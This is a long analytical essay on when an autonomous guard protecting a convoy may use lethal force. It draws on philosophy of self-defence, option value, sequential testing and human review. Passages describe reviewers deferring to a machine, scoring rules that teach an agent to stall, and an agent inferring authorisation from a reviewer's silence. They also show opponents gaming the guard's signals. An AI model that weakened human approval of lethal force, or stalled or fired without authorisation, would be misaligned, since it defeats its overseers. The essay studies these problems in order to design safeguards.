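The philosopher Bas van der Vossen defends a minority view that would make some harmless people liable to defensive harm. On this view, people lose their right not to be harmed if they act in a way that gives someone enough evidence to believe they pose an unjust threat. Rivera-López and Venezia (2024), in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, argue that liability depends on the facts instead. Van der Vossen's view has the advantage that defenders can only act on their evidence, but that is a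 reason to excuse a defender and does not show that the other person has lost a right. If a man reaches for his phone and someone reasonably mistakes it for a gun, the man has done nothing to forfeit his right to life.

### When a mistake wrongs the person harmed

In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Bolinger (2020) compares two cases in which a woman tasers a man who turns out to be harmless. In Stalker, Alex follows Dahlia through the dark, stops when she stops, and rushes at her in an alley. He only wants to scare her, but she tasers him. In Testimony, an extremely reliable source tells a dignitary that Alishan is an assassin and that she can survive only by striking first. She tasers him when he comes to shake her hand, but the source was wrong.

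Most people think that Dahlia does not wrong Alex but that the dignitary does wrong Alishan. Bolinger explains the difference by noting that Alex did something people generally recognise as threatening and could easily have avoided doing it. Alishan had no way of knowing that a handshake would look like an attack. The strength of the evidence can't explain the difference, since the dignitary's evidence was excellent.

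Bolinger starts from the problem of sharing risk fairly. If all defenders judge for themselves, those who care least about harming strangers will strike soonest and be safest. Careful people will face more danger, and so will anyone in a group that others find suspicious. A shared rule can correct this by naming certain behaviours as signals of aggression. If the other person turns out to be harmless, a defender who responded to such a signal made a reasonable mistake, but one who acted on a private suspicion is responsible for the error.

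The rule is fair only if the defender has made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and has no evidence that undermines the signal. Everyone in the community must also be able to know that the behaviour makes them vulnerable to force, and must normally be able to avoid that behaviour without undue hardship. The force must be no more than a real attack would justify.

For the convoy, ignoring a warning light could meet these conditions if the public knows what the light means, drivers can see it and slowing down is safe. Changing lanes when the convoy does could not meet them, because no ordinary driver would know that it looks hostile. The guard may still require both signs before shooting, since every driver can then avoid being shot by slowing down at the light. A tip about a white saloon is like the dignitary's informant. However reliable the tip is, shooting the driver because of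 it would wrong them if it were false.

The conditions are hard for a foreign army to meet. Bolinger thinks visitors should generally learn the local conventions. In Afghanistan the soldiers were the visitors, but they expected residents to learn the soldiers' own code of flares and hand signals.

The theory also has a harsh consequence for people with a good reason to ignore a signal. If the driver taking a pregnant woman to hospital had ignored a clear and well-publicised warning, the soldier's mistake could have been reasonable, and the family would have had no grounds for complaint. Bolinger replies that defenders can't see other people's reasons, so if the rule made exceptions for hidden reasons, no one could tell from it when force is permissible. A machine weakens that reply somewhat, because it may be able to use the seconds it saves to check whether the car has turned on its hazard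 lights or is heading for a hospital. Bolinger also argues for simple signals because people can't do Bayesian calculations under pressure. Although a machine can, drivers still need to know in advance which behaviour might get them shot.

### Group statistics

Bolinger tests the rule on a third case, in which a woman withdraws cash at night in an area where, according to the statistics, most muggers at cash machines are Black men. A Black man named Avon hurries in from the rain and reaches into his coat for his wallet. She thinks he is drawing a gun and tasers him. Bolinger argues that her mistake wrongs him even if the statistics are correct, because he can't avoid being Black and can't use a cash machine without taking out his wallet. Such statistics also often reflect earlier injustice, which gives the group they describe less of a duty to reassure others.

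The convoy's designer could face the same temptation. Suppose 2,000 of every 10,000 approaching cars come from one poor district, and those cars include 60 of the 100 attackers. Suppose k is 10, which makes the threshold 83 percent. An agent that ignores where cars come from estimates only an 81 percent chance of an attack after all three signs, so it never fires. An agent that uses the district estimates 93 percent for those cars and 68 percent for the rest. It saves about 123 people in the convoy and kills about five innocent people, all from the district.

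This policy reduces weighted harm from 400 to about 323. A defender can add that everyone the agent shot had also ignored a public warning. The argument is strong, because without the statistic those 123 people die. But the policy protects the convoy by exposing people from the district to a risk that other drivers do not face. They could be killed for a moment's inattention at the warning light that their neighbours would survive. A designer should look for better evidence about individual cars before asking one group to bear that risk.

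The records themselves may also be biased. Bolinger cites experiments in which participants judged whether people in pictures were holding weapons or harmless objects. They more often saw a weapon that wasn't there when the person was Black. An agent that learned from records of such judgments could learn the same bias. In *Reasonable Mistakes and Regulative Norms* (2017), Bolinger argues that bias in the United States makes a rule based simply on the defender's evidence unjust. Bolinger prefers to modify that rule but, if no modification works, would accept a strict rule under which no mistake is permissible.

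Even a local base rate is a kind of group statistic, because it makes everyone who lives beside a dangerous road more suspect. Ignoring it would be worse, since the guard would then fire with less justification on quiet roads. A reasonable compromise is to use one rate for everyone on the same road and to exclude ethnicity, home district and anything else drivers can't readily change.

### People who pretend to be dangerous

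Some harmless people look dangerous on purpose, such as a bluffer who points an unloaded gun or a would-be killer who pulls the trigger of a jammed one. Several philosophers add a clause to their theories to make bluffers liable. Clark's *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights* (2025) instead separates the right not to be harmed from the benefits that usually come with it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who culpably make themselves look like attackers keep the right on this account, but they lose the standing to complain or claim compensation, and they may not fight back or have others defend them.

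This helps explain two reactions that seem to conflict. Shooting a teenager who drove at the convoy on a dare would be terrible, but the teenager could hardly demand an apology. A critic of Clark might ask what is left of a right whose holder may not complain, resist or claim anything. One possible answer is that the right still gives other people a reason not to kill the holder. The guard should therefore give the teenager's death some weight, even though a real bomber's death counts for nothing.

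The guard usually can't tell a bluffer from an innocent driver in time. Christie illustrates this with a version of the doorbell case in which the twin knows about the escape and exploits the resemblance. He looks exactly like the innocent twin to the person opening the door. The guard's rule should therefore give every harmless person full weight and leave it to the investigation afterwards to determine who was bluffing.

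### A fixed floor or a sliding scale

Any finite k leads to disturbing results when enough lives are at stake. Suppose a bomb would kill all 1,000 people in the village the guard protects. At k = 5, the action threshold falls to 0.99 percent, just below the base rate, so the guard should fire at every car without waiting for any sign.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects to letting the certainty a soldier needs simply vary with the stakes, because this would sometimes permit soldiers to intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians. Haque proposes a fixed minimum under which a soldier may not intentionally kill anyone whom the soldier believes to be a civilian, or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant, however much is at stake. Above that minimum, the required certainty still varies with the harm that errors would cause and reflects the moral difference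 between killing and letting die. If the target of a planned killing poses no immediate threat, the soldier almost always needs conclusive reason to believe that the target is a combatant.

In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan (2019) accepts a floor but would set it at the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. Ferzan argues that a test based on belief causes conceptual and practical problems, and that the preponderance standard weighs the right values without counting how many people are on each side. Ferzan also argues that using the fact that killing is worse than letting die to raise the requirement further would be double counting. Someone who agrees would let the guard fire at 51 percent, while Haque might well require more.

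Ferzan's test is easier for a machine to apply, because a program can output a probability, but it is unclear what it would mean for a program to believe something reasonably. The test's weakness is that statistics alone could satisfy it. If 51 percent of the adults in a valley were fighters, a guard that treated the test purely as a probability could shoot any of them. Requiring a public signal from the individual as well would prevent this.

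Those who favour weighing have a strong objection to any floor. If there is a 40 percent chance that the car will destroy the village, holding back leads to 400 expected deaths among the villagers, while firing leads to 1.2 expected innocent deaths. A floor of 50 percent would still forbid firing. Schmitt and Schauss seem to favour weighing, since they hold in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that permissible doubt varies with the stakes. A defender of the floor can reply that the people in the car are not to blame for the size of the village, and that an attacker can always describe the stakes as enormous. The second point is strong when the attacker is a machine that estimates the stakes itself.

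The convoy's guard protects only four people, so it loses very little by having a floor. The floor rules out firing after two signs, when the probability is 46 percent, but waiting for the third sign was already better at both weights. If the signs share a cause and the true probability is 26 percent, the floor also rules out a shot that might have passed the calculation with a lower k or more people to protect. A designer should set a floor of at least 50 percent and then apply k above it. Any exception for catastrophes should require a decision by someone other than the agent.

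### Whether a protector may favour its principal

People expect a bodyguard to put the client first. Some philosophers think everyone may give extra weight to their own life and the lives of people close to them, even when this means harming someone who is not liable to be harmed. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, argues that special duties to particular people can change what counts as the lesser evil when someone defends them. Ferzan similarly argues that because soldiers owe duties to one another, the difference between killing and letting die should count for little when they protect each other.

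If the guard counted each life in the convoy double, the threshold at k = 5 would fall from 71 to 56 percent. The best argument for this is that a protector who lets a client die does something worse than a passer-by who fails to help. Lang gives a different kind of support in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, arguing that the defender's innocence explains the right to use force better than the attacker's liability does. The four people have done nothing that would oblige them to accept being killed.

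But the family in a harmless car is innocent too. If innocence permits the four to use force, it also permits the family to, and both sides may shoot. Critics also ask why, if people may favour their own lives, they may not trample innocent people who block an escape route, or even eat a baby to avoid starving. Supporters have proposed principles to rule out such cases, but those principles have counterintuitive results too.

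A permission based on love or self-preservation also probably does not pass to a machine bought for protection. A lifeguard must try harder than a passer-by to save a swimmer, but may not drown a stranger to do it. If every armed guard favoured its buyer, the risk of mistaken attacks would shift towards people who could not afford a guard, which is the unfairness Bolinger's rule is meant to prevent. The guard's special duty should therefore determine whom it protects and how much effort and money it spends on them, but should not lower k.

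A principal may, however, ask for less protection. Several philosophers think that defenders need the consent of the people they defend, or at least that those people must not have refused. According to the encyclopedia, Jonathan Parry proposes that defenders judging whether force is proportionate should leave out the benefit to anyone who validly refuses it. If two of the four told the guard not to kill for their sake, only two lives would count, and the threshold at k = 5 would rise to 83 percent. The guard would then hold fire even after all three signs had brought the probability to 81 percent.

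The other two passengers could reasonably complain that they lost their protection because of their companions' scruples. Parry's proposal follows from the idea that a benefit can't justify harm if the recipient has refused it, but that doesn't make the result easier for those two to accept. The owner should ask everyone before the convoy sets out, so that people who disagree can travel separately.

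### Whether a machine should sacrifice itself

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that autonomous weapons could behave more humanely than soldiers, partly because they do not need to protect themselves. A robot can hold its fire when it is unsure and, if necessary, accept its own destruction. On Haque's account, this is close to a duty. Soldiers must take whatever risks are needed to reach the required certainty, and must take further precautions unless these would increase their own risk substantially more than they reduce the risk to civilians. An unmanned vehicle risks no soldier's life, so it would have to accept much greater risk to itself and take more precautions.

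Suppose the escort vehicle can block the road whenever the alarm sounds, always shielding the convoy and never injuring a harmless driver. Over 10,000 approaches, bombs would destroy 95 escort vehicles, and the guard would save 380 people without killing anyone innocent. Firing on all three signs saves about 205 people and kills 24 innocent ones. Blocking the road therefore prevents about 199 more deaths, at a cost of less than half a vehicle per death prevented. Most people would think that a good use of money, even if the real figures were several times worse.

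The main objection to Arkin's argument, which also applies to Leys's proposal for swarms, is that once the guard is destroyed, nothing protects the four from a second bomber. The duty to accept destruction should therefore apply fully when the convoy has another guard or can escape, and less when the vehicle is the convoy's only protection. Arkin's argument also assumes that the machine has no interests, an assumption that would need to be reconsidered if there were good evidence that some AI systems did.

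The owner's earlier choices also matter. The encyclopedia discusses a defender who could have stopped an attacker with a taser but destroyed it, or deliberately left it at home, and then had to kill the attacker. The philosopher Jonas Haeg argues that such choices make force harder to justify against people who are not to blame for the threat they pose. An owner who leaves out a barrier or a warning light to save money can't fully justify a killing by saying the gun was the only option left.

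### What the owner owes afterwards

The theories differ on compensation. The owner owes nothing to a real, liable attacker and, on Clark's account, owes nothing to a bluffer either. In a lesser-evil case, many people think the person harmed has a claim to compensation because they never lost their right not to be harmed. Bolinger thinks that the dignitary's mistake wrongs Alishan, but that Dahlia owes Alex no compensation because her mistake was reasonable. On that view, a family that missed a clear and public warning would be owed nothing.

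This seems wrong for an owner of many guards. Dahlia faced one frightening night that she had not planned, whereas the owner chose a rule that benefits the convoy, knowing that over 10,000 approaches it would probably kill about 24 people who threatened nobody. Christie notes that many countries make people pay for harm from some risky activities even when nobody is to blame. That duty does not imply that the owner would have been liable to defensive force, since the two kinds of liability can have different grounds.

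If an agent kills a bystander by mistake, its owner should admit the error and pay the relatives, even when the agent followed its rule. The relatives lose income and need care, and an owner who has to pay for every mistaken attack has a reason to buy better sensors. Money can't compensate the dead, though, and payment could become a fee for killing if it replaces the other limits on force.

The owner also has a reason to say that the dead were attackers or bluffers. Someone independent should therefore decide who they were, and the owner should have to prove that the dead forfeited their claim. Bolinger's argument extends the duty to people whom the guard never shoots. If no rule can share the risk fairly, those who bear an unfair share are owed something for it. For the people who live beside the convoy's road, the owner could pay for a bypass or a warning light that every driver can see.

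## Decide whether to act now, wait, warn or ask a human

The calculations so far assumed that gathering evidence takes no time and that force always works. But the car keeps coming while the agent warns the driver and watches what happens, and a shot that would have stopped it at 200 metres may fail at 50. So the agent has to decide both what the evidence means and when to stop gathering it.

### The value of keeping an option open

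If better information may arrive later, that is a reason not to take an irreversible step now. Environmental economists call this the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher showed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or open to loggers. The authorities can preserve the forest now and still log it later, but they can't undo logging.

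Suppose a preserved forest will turn out to be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal odds, and logging it is worth 6. If nobody will ever learn which, preserving it is worth 5 on average, so the authorities should log. If they will find out next year, they can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 10 and log it if it is worth nothing. That plan is worth 8 on average, 2 more than logging now, so the option to decide later is worth 2.

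Whatever the numbers, choosing after learning the facts does at least as well on average as making the best single choice beforehand. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) proves this in a few lines and applies it to a remote tract of Mexico where a wild grass might yield a new kind of maize. In its partly invented figures, developing the land has expected future benefits of about $3.1 billion, and preserving it only about $0.8 billion. Keeping the choice open is still worth about $0.3 billion, because the grass could turn out to be far more valuable than expected.

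The benefit of waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. The OECD defines this benefit, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. For example, a guard gains no such value by waiting in thick fog if it sees nothing new.

The effect also isn't fully general. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that it holds for an all-or-nothing irreversible choice and for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways. But a saver who expects better information about investment returns may save more or less today, depending on their risk aversion. Saving more would let them use the information, but expecting it also makes the future less worrying, which is a reason to spend. A firm that expects to learn more about its product's selling price after ordering machinery may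 also order more or less.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than Epstein's work suggested, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. The dispute matters little for a shot at a car, which is either fired or not, but it could matter for choices of degree, such as how far ahead of the convoy to send the escort vehicle.

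### Why the effect does not settle the convoy's choice

These proofs assume that only one of the options is irreversible. A forest that nobody logs this year is still there next year. If the guard holds fire, it can still fire a few seconds later, but by then it may be too late to save anyone.

Sunstein makes the same point about climate change. The American judge Richard Posner argued for cutting emissions early, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and early cuts preserve the option to stop warming more cheaply later. Others used the same reasoning to argue for delay, because money spent on new power plants can't be recovered either. Sunstein concludes that irreversibility may lie "on all sides" and that the choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are.

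A modest change in how long damage lasts can reverse the choice between acting now and waiting, even when the uncertainty is the same. In an example from Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), society can adopt a policy now, at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion, or wait ten years to learn how much damage the pollution does. If the pollutant disappears at 2 percent a year, waiting is better by about $0.09 billion. At 1 percent a year, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by about $0.16 billion.

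For the convoy, the corresponding quantities are how much the agent will learn by waiting and how quickly force will become ineffective. A general preference for caution can't replace measuring them, particularly since firing and waiting can both look cautious.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a car that has set off the alarm has a 16 percent chance of attacking. Firing immediately stops an attacker 90 percent of the time, while firing after flashing the light and waiting for a response works 70 percent of the time. As before, 90 percent of attackers and 20 percent of harmless drivers ignore the light. The other 10 percent of attackers pretend to comply, then reach the convoy and kill all four people.

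If the agent warns and then fires at a driver who ignores the light, the expected harm at k = 1 is

0.161 × (0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4) + 0.839 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.57

The 1.2 is the average number of deaths in the convoy when the agent fires at an attacker and has a 30 percent chance of failing. The last term accounts for harmless drivers who miss the light. The table gives the expected harm per car for this plan and three others. In the last plan, the agent uses the seconds after the warning to see whether the car also changes lanes with the convoy.

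| Plan after the alarm | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 1.74 | 8.45 |
| Never fire | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Warn, and fire if the driver ignores it | 0.57 | 1.92 |
| Warn, and fire only if the driver ignores it and changes lanes too | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The value of information is how much a test lowers expected harm compared with the best choice without it. At k = 1 that choice is never firing, and the warning alone lowers expected harm by about 0.07 lives per alarm, or 41 lives over 10,000 approaches. The delay removes most of the warning's potential value. If force still worked 90 percent of the time after the warning, the expected harm of warning and then firing would be 0.46. This plan remains better than never firing as long as force works at least 58 percent of the time after the warning.

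At a weight of k = 5, the agent would hold fire whatever the driver did, so the warning alone does not help it decide whether to fire. An ignored warning raises the probability of an attack to 46 percent, but when force works only 70 percent of the time, that probability must reach 78 percent to justify firing. The problem is the quality of the test, since an instant and perfect one would be worth 0.58 lives per alarm at either weight.

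A test that is useless alone can be useful when combined with another. At k = 5, an ignored warning followed by a lane change raises the probability to 81 percent, just above the threshold. The combined plan is also the best of the four at k = 1, and it is the only one of the two warning plans that meets a 50 percent minimum for certainty. But if watching for the lane change takes so long that force works less than 58 percent of the time, an agent with k = 5 shouldn't fire even after seeing both the ignored warning and the lane change.

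A test can also come too late to be worth running. Suppose other evidence had already put the probability of an attack at 95 percent. At k = 1, firing immediately would cause 0.48 units of expected harm, warning first would cause 1.43, and simply holding fire would cause 3.8. Fisher and Hanemann's distinction between option value and the value of information explains why a warning helps an agent a lot once it has decided not to fire yet, even though firing immediately would cause less expected harm.

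Besides informing the agent, a warning gives harmless drivers a way to avoid being shot and may persuade a hesitant attacker to turn back, so there is reason to flash the light even at k = 5. The law of armed conflict also requires an effective warning in some attacks if circumstances permit, so an agent should not skip one merely because shooting earlier scores slightly better in the calculation.

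### When to stop gathering evidence

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for deciding when to stop testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald originally developed for quality control in factories. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios as observations arrive and compares the product with two boundaries. The tester accepts one hypothesis if the product is above the upper boundary, accepts the other if it is below the lower boundary, and otherwise takes another observation. If the tolerable false-positive and false-negative rates are α and β, the boundaries are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

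Suppose the convoy's designer will accept firing on 1 percent of harmless cars and failing to fire on 10 percent of attackers. The upper boundary is then 90 and the lower one about 0.1. The alarm brings the product to 19, an ignored warning raises it to 85.5, and a matching lane change raises it to 427.5. The agent would fire after the third sign, because only then does the product exceed 90.

The boundaries should depend on the base rate and the harm each error would cause, but this method leaves out the base rate. If one approach in 100 is an attack, a car exactly on the upper boundary has only a 48 percent chance of attacking.

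They also have to move as time runs out. The figures below use the convoy's numbers and assume that one warning is the only remaining test.

| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Time for one warning** | Hold fire below 14%, let the warning decide between 14% and 60%, fire at once above 60% | Hold fire below 44%, let the warning decide between 44% and 88%, fire at once above 88% |
| **No time for another test** | Fire above 42% | Fire above 78% |

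At k = 1, the car with a 16 percent chance of attacking is just inside the range where a warning can change the decision, but at k = 5 it is well outside that range. Once there is no time for another test, each range shrinks to a single threshold.

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, prove a more general version of this result for a decision-maker who knows only the probability of the deadline arriving at each moment. The two boundaries still move towards each other and eventually meet. The proof assumes that the penalty for missing the deadline is at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. If it is smaller, the decision-maker may prefer running out of time to guessing, and the range between the boundaries, where it keeps looking, may widen. A designer who penalises wrong decisions but barely penalises indecision could therefore train an agent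 to stall when the convoy needs an answer.

Frazier and Yu also assume that the deadline doesn't depend on what is true. On the road it does, because only a real attacker can make it too late to save the four. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which a company interviews a job candidate who may accept another offer at any moment, and good candidates tend to disappear sooner. Except in degenerate cases, the company gains nothing by rejecting a candidate early, so it can keep interviewing until time runs out and has to act early only to hire.

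The guard also gains nothing by committing early to holding fire. Even if the probability falls to 2 percent after the driver slows, the agent should keep watching, since the driver could be pretending. The absence of an attack is evidence too, because a car that has been close enough to kill everyone for ten seconds and has not exploded is less likely to be a bomb than when it arrived.

A badly designed score for timing can teach an agent to wait too long. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that if every verdict before a fixed deadline earns the same reward, the best test pushes its verdicts towards the deadline. When it tests the average of normally distributed observations, it never reaches a positive verdict early. An agent trained on such a score would wait until the car had almost reached the convoy. The score for stopping an attacker should instead fall as force becomes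 less likely to work.

### Measures short of killing

The guard usually has more choices than shooting to kill or holding fire. The table ranks five of them by how much the agent can undo if the car turns out to be harmless.

| Measure | What happens to a harmless driver | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Moving the convoy away** | Usually nothing | Lost time |
| **Shielding it with the escort vehicle** | A blocked road, perhaps a collision | Delay, perhaps a damaged car |
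| **Warning** | A fright, perhaps a swerve | Usually nothing, unless the driver crashes |
| **Disabling the car** | A wrecked engine, perhaps injury or death | Some harm that money can repair and some that it can't |
| **Lethal force** | Death | Two dead people |

The order of the first three can change with the road, since a sudden turn on a mountain pass may be more dangerous than a flashing light. Each step uses up seconds, so the agent can turn the convoy, move the escort vehicle and flash the light at the same time instead of working through the ranking one step at a time.

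Moving away gives the other measures more time to work. If it kept force 85 percent effective after a warning, instead of 70 percent, the expected harm of warning and then firing at k = 1 would fall from 0.57 to 0.49. That reduction is larger than the value of the warning itself. Moving also helps test whether the driver is a threat, because an innocent driver has little reason to follow a convoy onto a side road. The matching lane change was good evidence for the same reason.

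Shielding weakens the case for firing because it reduces the harm an attacker can do. Suppose the escort vehicle is in position and a bomb would now kill one person in the convoy instead of four. Even if force always worked, the action threshold at k = 5 would rise from 71 to 91 percent, and the agent should not fire at a car with an 81 percent chance of attacking. An agent that keeps the old threshold after shielding the convoy will kill people unnecessarily.

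Being able to disable the car changes the calculation most. Suppose a shot at the engine after a warning stops an attacker 60 percent of the time and gives each person in the car a 10 percent chance of dying. At k = 5, that shot is justified only if the probability of an attack is above 29 percent. The probability is below that after the alarm alone, but above it once a warning has been ignored. So the warning, which didn't help an agent that could only shoot to kill, now determines whether the agent shoots at the engine, and the expected harm falls from 0.64 to 0.46 per alarm.

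If the agent can shoot at the engine instead, it should rarely shoot to kill. At k = 5, shooting to kill does less expected harm than shooting at the engine only when the probability of an attack is above about 96 percent. Even at k = 1, the threshold is about 82 percent.

All of this depends on how dangerous the "disabling" shot is. If it had a 50 percent chance of killing each person in the car, its threshold at k = 5 would be 68 percent, and an ignored warning would no longer justify it. Bullets aimed at an engine can hit the driver, and a car that loses power at speed can roll over. A court may therefore treat the shot as lethal force, whatever the maker calls it. The maker should test the shot on moving cars with crash dummies inside before allowing the agent to use it on weaker evidence.

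### Human approval as one more test

Many people would want a human to approve any lethal shot. In the decision rule, asking for approval counts as another test. The answer takes time, and the reviewer will sometimes approve shots at harmless cars and refuse shots at attackers. The reviewer may also go along with whatever the machine recommends.

Past incidents illustrate each problem. The Gettysburg's watch captain was slow to order a ceasefire, the crew of the Vincennes misread an altitude that their combat system had recorded correctly, and the Patriot operators had little basis for overruling their computer. According to Oliverio, witnesses at the September 2026 hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

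We can't tell from these cases how common the problems are, and a rate from a warship would not apply to a road. The owner has to measure the delay and the errors with the people who will review the decisions. Invented figures can still show how much both matter. Suppose the guard has no way to disable the car, k is 5, and the car has shown all three signs. Force has a 70 percent chance of working now and a 60 percent chance after the reviewer answers.

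| What the agent does after three signs | Expected harm per car |
|---|---|
| Holds fire | 3.25 |
| Fires without asking | 2.85 |
| Asks a careful reviewer, who approves 95% of shots at attackers and 40% at harmless cars | 2.15 |
| Asks a deferential reviewer, who approves 98% and 90% | 3.03 |

The careful reviewer helps a lot, despite approving two in every five shots at harmless cars. The deferential reviewer is worse than no reviewer, because the delay lets more attackers through and the reviewer approves nearly every shot. If a reviewer takes the same time and approves 95 percent of shots at attackers, asking is worthwhile only when that reviewer also refuses at least about 22 percent of shots at harmless cars.

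The owner has to measure these rates on cars that the agent has already judged suspicious. A reviewer who easily clears ordinary traffic may be fooled by the same speeding driver who fooled the agent, particularly if both are watching the same video. A second camera angle, or a call to the hospital the car seems to be heading for, may help more than a second opinion on that video.

Even conscientious reviewers can start deferring to the agent. If the agent asks only about cars with all three signs, 81 percent of its requests concern real attackers, so a reviewer who approves everything will usually be right. After a month of correct approvals, it becomes hard to seriously consider refusing the next request. One remedy is to mix in recordings of cars known to be harmless and count how many the reviewer approves. Another is to have the reviewer record a judgment before seeing the agent's, though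 the convoy may not have time for this.

The agent can save time by alerting the reviewer when the alarm sounds, instead of waiting for the third sign. The reviewer can then study the car while the driver responds to the light. If this removes the extra delay, the careful reviewer's figure falls from 2.15 to 1.84. But the reviewer would receive 590 alerts over 10,000 approaches instead of 63, and 495 of the 590 would be false. A reviewer could manage that for one convoy, but possibly not for twenty.

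A passenger could do the reviewing without a radio link, but is frightened, has their life at stake and may not have seen the car before the alarm. A remote reviewer is calmer, but a poor connection may prevent them from helping. An owner who can use both should test which makes fewer errors and decide beforehand whose answer prevails if they disagree.

### If no answer comes

A reviewer's silence is not approval, because the reviewer may be thinking, may have left the desk or may never have received the request. The Iranian operator who shot down flight 752 fired after failing to reach the command centre.

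While the agent waits for an answer, it should keep moving the convoy away, shielding it and warning the driver. If no answer arrives before the last moment when force could help, it should not shoot to kill unless a human authorised that specific case in advance. It may still shoot at the engine if the owner has allowed it to do so without a reviewer's approval and the evidence meets the threshold for that shot.

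On the convoy's figures, this restraint adds very little expected harm at k = 5. After the wait, force works 60 percent of the time, so the threshold for firing is 80.6 percent, just below the 81.2 percent probability of an attack. Once k is above about 5.2, holding back is better.

At k = 1, however, holding fire after a silent wait leads to about 1.6 more deaths per car than firing, and the people in the convoy could fairly object to dying because of a dropped connection. The owner can address this before the journey by giving written permission to fire on a particular road during a set period. The permission should state what the agent must observe first, including a measured distance and closing speed that don't depend on its own classification of the car. It should also expire, so that a decision made for one dangerous afternoon doesn't apply all year.

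A person with time to think decides whether to give such a permission, and an investigator can later ask who gave it and why. If the agent infers permission from silence, the investigator has nobody to question. The owner also has a reason to tolerate a bad connection, because the agent shoots more freely whenever the link is down.

The agent should check the link every few seconds, so it knows before an alarm whether anyone can answer. If the link is already down, waiting for a reply wastes time the agent could use to give another warning. It is usually better to stop the convoy somewhere safe until the link is back, or to turn around.

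## Allow for opponents and other machines that respond to the rule

The calculations so far assumed that attackers' behavior was fixed, with 90 percent of them ignoring the warning light compared with 20 percent of harmless drivers. Once attackers know that ignoring the light gets people shot, they can slow down as often as harmless drivers do. If they do, 20 percent of each group ignores the light, the likelihood ratio drops from 4.5 to 1.0, and the agent can't use the light to distinguish attackers from harmless drivers.

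An agent that still uses the old ratio will report an 81 percent chance of attack for a car with all three signs, when the true figure is 49 percent. Over 10,000 approaches, firing at every car with all three signs saves about 46 people in the convoy instead of 205 and still kills 24 innocent people, which at k = 5 is worse than never firing.

An opponent can also ruin the test by changing what harmless drivers do. Suppose accomplices park a lorry with dazzling lamps beside the road, so that 90 percent of harmless drivers miss the warning. The ratio is again 1, and the true probability is again 49 percent. The agent stops as many attackers as before, but it kills 107 innocent people instead of 24.

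*Strategic Classification* (2015) models this kind of problem as a game. One player publishes a rule for sorting people, and the other can then change how they appear to get a better result, at some sacrifice. A sign is therefore reliable only if faking it requires a large sacrifice. A bomber sacrifices almost nothing by slowing down, but stopping 150 metres away until the convoy has gone means giving up the attack.

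### Hiding behind the rule and setting it off

A cautious rule gives attackers a reason to pose as civilians or stay just inside its limits. French troops were sent to the Central African Republic to prevent further violence after the outbreak of 2013 and 2014. A human rights investigator told Gaston that armed gangs there knew the troops' rules would keep them from intervening, and sometimes threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the soldiers. This is one person's account, but it shows how a defender's restraint can harm the people being defended. The gangs could kill the people the soldiers were there to protect, so they had little reason to attack the soldiers.

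Opponents can exploit exemptions in a similar way. A French commander in Afghanistan told Gaston that during firefights someone would often run between compounds, apparently resupplying the fighters. The commander's troops would shoot if it was clear that the runner was doing this, unless the runner was a child, as was often the case. The exemption gave fighters a reason to use children, though the commander did not say they chose children for that reason.

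Removing an exemption puts the people it protected at risk. After Taliban fighters learned to shoot and then drop their weapons, a German lawyer thought troops might come to treat this as a known pattern and fire without waiting for another hostile sign. That would defeat the trick, but troops could also kill a fighter who had really given up.

An attacker can exploit a rule that reacts too readily to make the agent harm innocent people. Leys gives the example of Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Hamas could put a targeting radar on the roof of a school and trick a Harpy into attacking first. The drone would correctly identify the radar but could still kill the children underneath it. Hamas might prefer this to firing rockets from the school, because rocket fire could strengthen Israel's claim to self-defence.

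On the convoy's road, an insurgent group could pay a teenager to race towards the vehicles, then film the shooting. Raising the action threshold would make such a shooting harder to provoke, but it would also make it easier for a real bomber to get through. Blocking the road with the escort vehicle avoids that trade-off because it works even if a bomber has learned to drive like a local farmer, or if someone has tricked a farmer into driving in a threatening way.

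### Why two peaceful defenders might both strike first

Sometimes the apparent attacker is another defender who is just as frightened. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

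Schelling's payoffs for two such sides, A and B, are:

| | B holds fire | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds fire** | 1 for each | −0.5 for A, 0.5 for B |
| **A strikes** | 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B | 0 for each |

Peace is the best outcome for both, since even a successful surprise attack is worth only half as much. But B might attack anyway, with probability P, through malice, a malfunction or a false alarm. Holding fire is then worth (1 − P) − 0.5P to A, and striking is worth 0.5(1 − P), so holding fire is better as long as P is below 50 percent.

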